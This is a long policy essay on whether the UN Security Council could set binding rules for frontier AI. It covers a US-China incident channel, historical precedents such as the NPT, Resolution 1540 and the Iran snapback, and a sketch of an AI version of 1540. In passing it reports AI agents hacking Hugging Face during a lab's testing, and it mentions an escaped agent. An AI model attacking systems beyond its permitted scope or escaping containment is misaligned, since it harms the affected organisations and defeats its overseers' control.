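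The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. They did not promise to limit any model, admit inspectors or share test results. Before the summit they had discussed notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of national security, according to The Straits Times, but the announcement contained no such threshold. It also did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

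The two governments described the arrangement differently, beginning with its name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Scope of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
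| Wider purpose | Managing risks and avoiding misunderstandings between the two countries | A contribution to global governance, with the UN at the centre |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use his term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". Elsewhere in this field, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people. Taken literally, the American name would therefore exclude every model that has caused an incident so far, which neither government appears to intend.

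According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue within the existing trade consultations and had already held a first session. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits this account. This arrangement puts the dialogue under senior leaders who meet regularly, but the AI talks might stop if the tariff talks collapsed.

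Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. Either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November session was still due and that neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By the start of December, neither government appears to have announced that the session had taken place or that the channel was working.

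Much of the remaining work is domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to notify each other. US officials cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent that an American company has not disclosed to them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations allow.

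### Whether the channel helps the Council or replaces it

China's government presents the bilateral talks as a route to global governance under the UN. The Center on International Cooperation, which calls the deal narrow, also suggests that the UN's processes might eventually bring such efforts together. This could happen if the two governments agreed on a definition of a serious incident and offered it to other countries. A Council draft that used their definition would be much harder for either of them to veto.

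Nothing in the announced terms suggests this yet. They do not mention the Council or commit the two governments to telling others about an alert. A country whose hospitals had lost their computers could learn the cause later than Washington and Beijing, or never. The channel might even reduce the two governments' interest in a wider system, because each would already receive the warnings it wants most.

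The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of an accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Neither arrangement became a Council rule. A worldwide duty to warn other countries of nuclear accidents came only in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, through a treaty negotiated at the IAEA. So far the AI channel looks more like the 1963 link than a step toward a Council resolution.

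### Two Council texts from autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a resolution, drafted by Greece, on digital technology and children in armed conflict. Armed groups use social media and other platforms to recruit and exploit children. The UN recorded 38,558 grave violations against children in 2025. All fifteen members supported the resolution's aim. They still negotiated for several months, partly over how far the text should go on digital technology and cooperation with technology companies, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news.

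The resolution requires very little and imposes no new rules on governments or companies. The Council urged governments to strengthen their commitment to their existing duties under international law, including when people use digital technology to commit or assist violations. It encouraged them to teach children to recognise online risks and to consider partnerships with companies, for example to encourage digital service providers to design products that reduce children's exposure to harmful content and contact. The Council also asked the UN's special representative for children and armed conflict to collect good practices, and encouraged the Secretary-General to include lessons in his reports if resources allowed.

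The second text is a presidential statement on terrorism, which members prepared for the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks. UN News, republished by Global Issues, reported on the day that they were set to adopt it, their first on the subject in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, with disagreements over which groups to name and over new language on technology. Briefers were expected to discuss militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms.

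This statement was not binding, so even strong wording on AI would not have required a government to act. The difficulty of the talks is more revealing, because terrorism is the subject on which the great powers' interests should overlap most. The Council adopted binding rules on terrorism within three weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, but in 2026 its members struggled over the statement's references to technology.

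These are only two texts, and neither is mainly about frontier models. They suggest that when the permanent members agree, the Council usually issues recommendations, unless a shock makes the members want to go further.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Resolution 255

The best precedent for rivals writing rules together is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Geneva disarmament committee that negotiated it, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. They disagreed mainly over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the plan, and on 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts. They had not yet agreed on inspections, so they left that article blank and completed it the following January.

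Other governments then secured changes, including a stronger commitment to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France had stayed away from the Geneva committee, and the People's Republic of China took no part. Neither joined the treaty until 1992.

The Council adopted Resolution 255 a week after the Assembly's vote. Countries giving up nuclear weapons wanted to know who would protect them from those that kept the weapons. The Council recognised that it, and above all its permanent members with nuclear weapons, would have to act immediately under the Charter if such a country faced a nuclear attack or threat. It also welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would help a victim that had joined the treaty. Ten members voted for the resolution, while Algeria, Brazil, France,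 India and Pakistan abstained.

This guarantee was weak because the three governments promised to act through the Council, where an attacker with a permanent seat could veto the response. It was most credible against Beijing, which had tested a bomb in 1964 but did not yet hold China's seat. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, was not reassured and never joined the treaty. In 1995 the Council adopted a fuller version, Resolution 984, and this time all five permanent members gave assurances.

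A similar process for AI might start with an American and Chinese draft, which other countries would amend, and end with a Council promise to help victims of AI-assisted attacks. But by 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, and the treaty did not require either to fall behind the other. The United States is still trying to keep its lead in AI, and McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so any rule on chips, security or testing could affect which of them wins.

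### A version of Resolution 1540 for AI

Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for binding rules that all five permanent members might accept. An AI version would have to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough specialised chips and data centres can run the model. The outline below keeps 1540's structure and adds a duty to report incidents.

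| Clause | Whom it would bind | Effect on the leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The spread to non-state actors of AI capabilities for mass-casualty attacks is a threat to the peace | Nobody directly, but it opens the way to Chapter VII | None |
| 2. Governments shall not help non-state actors use AI to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | All governments | None, unless a government gave such help through a laboratory |
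| 3. Governments shall make it a crime to use AI for this purpose or knowingly help others do so | All governments and, through their laws, people and companies on their territory | Covers deliberate help, but not ordinary development |
| 4. Governments shall make developers protect the weights of designated models against theft | Mainly the United States and China | Direct, through national law |
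| 5. Governments shall control transfers of those weights and make data-centre companies check large customers | Governments that host developers or data centres | Direct, with the greatest effect on companies that publish their weights |
| 6. Governments shall report serious AI incidents to a Council committee | All governments | Laboratories would have to report to their own governments first |
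| 7. Nothing in the resolution restricts AI work under a government's lawful authority | Nobody; this is an exemption | Excludes military work and perhaps other licensed development |
| 8. A committee shall review national reports and arrange assistance | All governments | No inspections |

Clauses 4 to 6 would reach OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba only through the American and Chinese governments. As in 1540, each government would decide which protections were "appropriate" and "effective". The US government could report that its companies' existing security was sufficient, and a committee that worked by consensus could not overrule it. If the resolution dealt only with non-state actors, clause 4 might not require guarding weights against foreign intelligence services, which is harder than guarding them against criminals.

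Clause 5 would probably be the hardest to negotiate. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models, and nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face urged the Council to support more open-source AI because he fears the concentration of power in a few companies and countries. China could demand an exemption for published models, and could object that the United States would use the clause to justify its restrictions on chip sales. It could also insist on cutting parts of an American draft, as it did with Resolution 1540.

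The exemption in clause 7 matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors by their lack of lawful authority, so a government could argue that a private laboratory with a licence or defence contract is not a non-state actor. Clause 4 would still apply if its drafters named developers separately, but a broad exemption could exclude a company from much of the resolution.

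The definition would also exclude hostile acts by states. In November 2026 France accused a cyber unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards of sabotaging refrigeration in about 700 supermarkets, according to The Tribune. If the accusation is right, a rule limited to non-state actors would not have covered the attack, even if the hackers had used a frontier model.

This outline also would not prevent the accidents that led France to call the September meeting. The attack on Hugging Face came out of testing at a lawful company and involved no terrorists. To deal with such cases, the Council would need another clause requiring governments to make developers test and contain dangerous systems. That clause would change how laboratories work more than any other. Kratsios warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so the United States seems likely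 to veto such a clause under the present administration.

### Whether the authors would exempt themselves

Critics can reasonably object that the great powers tend to agree on rules for everyone else, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Resolution 1540. The next view of the Council places more weight on these double standards.

Unequal rules may still make other countries safer. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason, along with American alliances, pressure on individual governments and the cost of building a bomb. Many governments without nuclear weapons evidently preferred an unequal treaty to the risk that their neighbours would get the bomb.

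The objection also applies less well to AI. Duties to protect weights and report incidents would fall mainly on the countries with the leading developers, and those same countries would write the text. If the United States and China exempted themselves from clauses 4 to 6, those clauses would have almost no effect. The two countries could still limit the clauses to precautions they already wanted their companies to take, and leave out the testing and licensing that Bengio proposed.

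A partial remedy has a precedent in nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and some of those countries complained that this would burden their industries but not American companies. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. The United States could make a similar offer for AI laboratories, building on Amodei's invitation to outside evaluators. But it would decide which laboratories to leave out, and the most capable models might be among the first it excluded.

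## The view that the Council is the wrong body to set AI rules

Several governments don't want the Council to govern AI, but their reasons conflict. The United States opposes control of AI by any international body. Russia wants other parts of the UN to deal with AI. Many developing countries would accept international rules if they had a larger part in writing them. China shares much of their criticism and has founded its own AI organisation.

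### The American objection to international control

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. He wanted sovereign nations to make their own decisions and dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation.

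In February 2026 he took the same message to a summit in Delhi and urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology (New India Abroad, *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). His sovereignty argument therefore also serves American exporters. He returned to the Council in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He still maintained that AI's rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures, dpa-AFX reported. He said governments should instead build their own expertise and institutions.

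Another American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, gave the General Assembly a different reason in February 2026. She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to AP (2026). This leaves room for work among allies, and Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw possible benefits in coordinating with partners on some threats to national security.

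None of these arguments is specific to the Council. If anything, the Council should worry Washington the least of any UN body, because the United States can veto its decisions but not the Assembly's. American policy has also changed with the presidency. Under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and convened a Council briefing on AI that December.

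### Russia's preference for other forums

Russia accepts a UN role in AI but doubts that the Council should play a large part in it. In September 2025 its representative questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate. He also complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states", which might use the Council to protect their lead in the technology. A year later Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, added that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats for their views to be properly heard, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026).

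Repkin named two bodies he considered more suitable. The Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on information security, could discuss cyberattacks that use AI. A group of government experts in Geneva, which first met in 2017, already works on autonomous weapons under a treaty on inhumane weapons. In early September 2026, the group agreed on a report with a working definition of autonomous weapons and common understandings on how international law applies to them.

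The complaint about seats has some basis. Six of the Council's fifteen members in 2026 belonged to NATO: the United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia. That is 40% of the Council, while NATO's 32 members make up about 17% of the UN. But six votes are three short of the nine needed for a resolution, and Russia can veto any substantive text. Western members can choose the subject of a meeting when they hold the presidency and can make Russia cast an embarrassing veto, but they cannot impose AI rules on it.

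Russia also has an interest in slow forums. The Geneva group works by consensus, so any participating government can block an agreement there without casting a public veto. Russia's ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to the Russian site 72News (2026). The site also reported in November that the UN had put off discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028. Russia isn't always satisfied with universal forums either. In December 2024, it and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

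### Developing countries and rules written elsewhere

At the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries must be more than "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also wanted them to have a proper part in shaping the standards they are expected to follow, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Her country held an elected seat, which allowed it to vote on drafts but not to veto them.

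Others had made similar points a year earlier. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He did not want the continent to become a "lab rat" for military uses of AI. Sierra Leone objected that a few countries and companies were making most of the decisions about AI and its regulation. Pakistan warned against turning AI into a tool of coercion and wanted any system of governance to have the UN's legitimacy.

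Few of these governments asked the Council to stay out. Sierra Leone thought the Council had a critical role in promoting responsible use, Guyana thought it had a responsibility to prevent misuse, and Panama wanted it to promote independent audits of AI systems. Brazil came closer to objecting at the Council's first AI debate, in July 2023, when it argued that the General Assembly was better suited to long-term discussion of AI because every country has a seat there.

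The disagreement is therefore mostly about who writes the rules. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, asked for "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance when the Assembly created its AI bodies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025). The details matter to these countries. A hospital or university that cannot afford an American company's service can download a published Chinese model, and a Council rule against publishing model weights could take that option away. Requiring developers to test their systems, however, would put little burden on countries without large developers and might protect them.

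### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

China has the second-largest group of AI developers and a permanent seat, but its diplomats usually speak as if it were outside the small group of countries that makes the rules. In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that a few countries should not determine global governance of AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2026 he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, evidently meaning the United States.

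Unlike Russia, China has praised the Council's role. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called it "indispensable" and asked the Council to promote a joint international response to misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. This is the closest China has come to asking for Council action, but Ma did not propose sanctions, inspections or legal duties, and he wanted any rules to rest on broad consensus.

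Fu's speech a year later was similar. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and hoped countries would soon agree on a global framework, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026). He did not say the Council should adopt it. In July 2026 China had taken its more detailed proposals to the Global Mechanism, including international rules for cyberspace and a worldwide standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

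China appears never to have publicly supported a binding Council measure on AI, but it has not ruled one out. A measure against terrorists would fit its speeches best.

China has been building the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It has fewer than a fifth as many members as the UN, so it is far from the universal forum that China asks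 for elsewhere. Like any treaty body, it cannot bind countries that have not joined.

### The sanctions on Libya

Some critics of the Council argue that it is unfair and also predict that countries will stop obeying rules that the permanent members write for them. The best evidence for this prediction is the sanctions on Libya.

In November 1991 American and British prosecutors charged two Libyans with bombing Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, where 270 people had died three years earlier. The two governments wanted the men handed over for trial. Libya refused, arguing that a treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try them itself, and took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. On 31 March 1992 the Council used Chapter VII to ban flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it. Ten members voted for the sanctions and five abstained, including all three African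 members. Britain and the United States voted even though the dispute was largely their own, which Chapter VII allows. In November 1993 the Council added a freeze on some Libyan assets and a ban on some oil equipment, but it never banned Libya's oil exports.

In April 1992, the court declined to protect Libya because Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to override its rights under the treaty. Libya then offered to send the suspects to a neutral country. Nelson Mandela, by then South Africa's president, supported a compromise and objected that no country should be complainant, prosecutor and judge at once.

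In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which had more than fifty member states, decided that its members would stop complying with the sanctions on Libya in September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. They would ignore the flight ban immediately for religious and humanitarian trips and for the organisation's own business. Several African leaders then flew to Libya. In August the two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. Libya handed over the two men in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The judges later convicted one man and acquitted the other.

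Ian Hurd, an American political scientist, argues in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) that Libya opposed the sanctions by appealing to the principles its accusers claimed to defend, such as fair trials and respect for international courts. Enough governments were persuaded that the United States and Britain had to compromise to protect the Council's standing. His book *After Anarchy* (2007) argues more generally that much of the Council's power depends on other governments believing they ought to obey it.

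The compromise came between the African threat and the deadline, which fits Hurd's explanation well. But African governments had other motives too. The sanctions disrupted trade and travel, and Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, gave money to several of them. The open defiance also began only after six years, and the two suspects did stand trial. Unfair rules can evidently lose support without failing completely, and they last longer when they put little burden on other countries.

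### American exemptions from the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States never joined it and feared that it would prosecute American soldiers on UN missions. On 30 June 2002, the day before the court's founding treaty took effect, the United States vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia to get an exemption for them.

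Canada, New Zealand and many other countries protested that the Council had no right to rewrite a treaty, but on 12 July it unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the court not to investigate personnel from non-member countries over their work in UN-authorised operations. The exemption lasted twelve months, and the Council said it intended to renew it every year. It renewed it once, in Resolution 1487 of June 2003, when France, Germany and Syria abstained.

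The United States asked for another renewal in 2004, soon after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that a further exemption would discredit the Council. On 23 June the United States withdrew its draft because it could not count on nine votes, and the exemption lapsed a week later.

Elected members could end this privilege because it needed a fresh vote every year, and a permanent member cannot use its veto to pass a resolution that lacks enough votes. A resolution exempting AI developers indefinitely would be safer for a permanent member, which could veto any repeal. The loss of credibility was also limited. In March 2005, when the Council referred the war in Darfur to the court, it again exempted personnel from countries that had not joined the court, other than Sudan.

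### The 2004 objections to Council legislation

About fifty governments spoke at the Council's open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before it adopted Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. India accepted that the problem was urgent but worried that the Council was taking on wider powers to legislate for everyone. Indonesia argued that countries should take on legal obligations voluntarily. Pakistan thought a body in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was a poor choice to oversee nonproliferation. Supporters replied that terrorists would not wait the years it would take to negotiate a treaty.

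The German lawyer Stefan Talmon defended the Council's power to make such rules, within limits, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). In his view, the rules must respond to a threat to the peace and go no further than necessary. He also thought the Council should legislate only with broad support among UN members, because governments have to put the rules into national law. An AI resolution aimed at weapons of mass destruction would meet these conditions more easily than a general code for AI companies.

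Some states that objected to the Council's methods carried out its rules anyway. Pakistan passed a law on nuclear and biological exports in September 2004, and India passed one on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Pakistan was recovering from the A. Q. Khan scandal and India wanted access to American nuclear technology, so both had their own reasons to comply.

The comparison with Libya suggests that who wrote a resolution matters most when governments would lose a lot by complying. Governments might accept an AI rule against helping terrorists even if the United States and China wrote it. They would have more reason to resist a rule that cut them off from chips or published models while American and Chinese companies kept both.

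### The General Assembly's alternatives

The Assembly has created two bodies with the broad participation that the Council lacks. It did so by consensus in August 2025, after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain.

The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. Guterres proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, for three-year terms. Two are American and two are Chinese. In September 2026 the panel published a detailed account of the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation. By publishing such accounts, the panel can give small countries the same evidence as large ones, but it has no power to demand a company's records.

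The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. They discuss safe AI development, help for developing countries and how national rules fit together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025). The first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Dialogue cannot license a model, order an inspection or punish a government.

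The Assembly adopted its main decisions on non-military AI by consensus until 2026, when some governments began to vote against them.

| Date | Decision | Main sponsor or proposer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Encouraged safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Consensus |
| July 2024 | Encouraged help for developing countries with AI | China | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Created the panel and the Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain led the talks | Consensus |
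| February 2026 | Appointed the panel's members | Guterres | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
| November 2026 | Supported the panel and the Dialogue, and warned against monopolies in AI | Russia | 79 for, 57 against, 42 abstaining (committee vote) |

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for them, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian.

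The November draft was much more divisive. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), and Brazil, India and China voted for it. The text called for wider access to AI for developing countries and for protection of human rights, and it excluded military uses. Russia's delegation claimed that Western governments disliked the passages on sharing technology, but that is the sponsor's account of its opponents' motives. The draft probably also lost votes because governments distrusted Russia during its war in Ukraine.

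After the committee vote, the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but no result appears to have been published. Even if the Assembly adopts the draft, it will only be a recommendation.

### Whether universal forums can replace the Council

Supporters of Council action reply that the Assembly is inclusive but has little power. Countries can negotiate a binding treaty there, but each remains free not to join. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers.

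Guterres seems to want the universal bodies to prepare stronger rules. On 24 November 2026 he told the Council that countries should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted countries to work toward a framework with independent oversight, but he did not explain who would compel a government that refused.

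This reply does not change the American position, because the United States does not want binding international duties. Washington has less reason to worry about the Assembly because it is weak. In the Council, the United States could at least veto any attempt by hostile governments to control American companies.

Russia has more difficulty answering the reply. It says that inclusive forums should produce agreements that satisfy everyone, but such forums let any reluctant government delay, and Russia is often one of those governments. If it wants enforceable limits on anyone's AI, it will eventually need either the Council or a treaty that the leading AI countries join. Its complaint about Western seats would still stand, though Russia has shown little interest in giving up the privilege of its own seat.

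The choice between the General Assembly and the Council is harder for developing countries. They are more exposed to AI built abroad than the permanent members are, and an Assembly recommendation will not make an American or Chinese company report an accident. A binding Council resolution might, if both governments agreed to it. That would protect developing countries but leave them without a share in the decisions.

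The Council could answer part of their objection by changing how it drafts resolutions. Most countries got to speak on Resolution 1540 only days before the vote. For AI, the Assembly could first negotiate the standards, with evidence from the panel, and the Council could then make some of them binding. Developing countries would then have a real part in writing the text. But the United States and China could still remove any paragraph they disliked before the Council voted.

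## The view that enforcement must be placed beyond the veto

Even if developing countries helped to write an AI resolution, the United States or China could still veto its enforcement. Diplomats and researchers have tried to avoid this problem by abolishing the veto for one subject, reversing its effect, turning to the General Assembly, or bypassing the UN. The test for each design is whether it would constrain the United States or China if that government refused to restrain its own developers.

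### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven countries then on the Council and Canada. Only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and any plant able to make bomb material. The authority would also license less dangerous work and send inspectors to look for secret projects. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only when the system was working.

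Baruch wanted a treaty with fixed penalties for offences such as building a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. The permanent members would keep their veto on all other subjects.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a draft convention that banned atomic weapons and required all of them, finished or unfinished, to be destroyed within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The Soviet Union wanted the Council to deal with violations, with the veto intact. Each government had chosen the order that suited it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the United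 States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when three countries would leave the Council and therefore the commission. He gave Gromyko three days to agree. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked this inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. Baruch then accepted a Canadian compromise, under which the commission would approve his principles and leave the wording to a committee. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reports that the commission did so on 20 December, after Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion.

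On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report recommended that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. Gromyko objected that this broke the Charter, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto. In June 1948 it vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November but could not impose it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

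### Why the plan failed

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded. Stalin made the Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the introduction to Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. If they did not, better terms on the veto would probably not have changed their minds.

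The Soviet Union also had good reason to expect to lose votes. Most members of the early UN sided with the United States, so a rule that removed every permanent member's veto would in practice have exposed only the Soviet Union. The United States made the problem worse by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was discussing how to abolish such weapons.

Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's stress on punishment was a mistake. He believed Moscow would see it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance threatening war against the Soviet Union. If a great power seized the authority's plants, other countries would have to fight it or accept the seizure, whatever the voting rule.

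An AI treaty might put the largest data centres under an international authority and let a majority punish violations. But a treaty binds only the governments that join it, and the United States and China could each stay out. If one joined and later broke the rules, it could not veto its punishment, but someone would still have to impose it on a nuclear power.

### How the reverse veto works

The resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left every permanent member's veto in place but changed what a veto would do. Under an ordinary rule, Russia could have blocked any attempt to restore the sanctions on its partner. Resolution 2231 made their return the default. According to the text in the UN (2015) record of its adoption, the process had four steps:

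1. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed was "significant non-performance". It did not need a finding by the IAEA or a court.
2. The Council had thirty days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the country that complained reported within the thirty days that the issue was resolved, the process stopped.
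4. If the Council did not adopt the draft, six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Russia could vote for the draft in the second step but could not ensure that it passed, because the United States, Britain or France could each veto it alone. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so to restore the sanctions it needed either a permanent member to veto the draft or fewer than nine Council members to vote for keeping the sanctions lifted.

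The Council also limited the rule. Returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts for business that was allowed when companies signed them. The arrangement would expire after ten years, and the Council decided that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for any other country. Even so, Russia's ambassador at the time, Vitaly Churkin, praised the deal's "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements.

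### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States was the first to try to use the procedure, in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier but argued that it still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 listed it as one. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected the argument, and the Council president took no action. The Trump administration announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government agreed. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

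Britain, France and Germany had a stronger case when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025, because they had never left the deal. They offered to support an extension if Iran restored the IAEA's access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the agency in Cairo on 9 September, but the three governments did not think it had done enough.

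On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (UN, 2025). A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. The same four countries voted for it, and it failed by the same margin (UN, 2025). The three European governments and the United States hold that the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

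No member needed a veto to bring the sanctions back. The draft of 19 September got four votes and would have had only seven if the United States, Britain and France had all supported it. The sanctions returned because those who wanted to keep them lifted needed nine votes and did not have them.

### Sanctions without working machinery

Russia refused to accept the result. After the second vote, its representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China argued that the Europeans had no right to use the procedure, partly because the United States had abandoned the deal and the Europeans had failed to keep their own commitments under it.

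This dispute has left the sanctions without a working committee or expert panel. After the veto of the panel in September 2026, France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN like the one that watches North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). On 27 October, Russia and China opposed even the agenda for a meeting on Iran but lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

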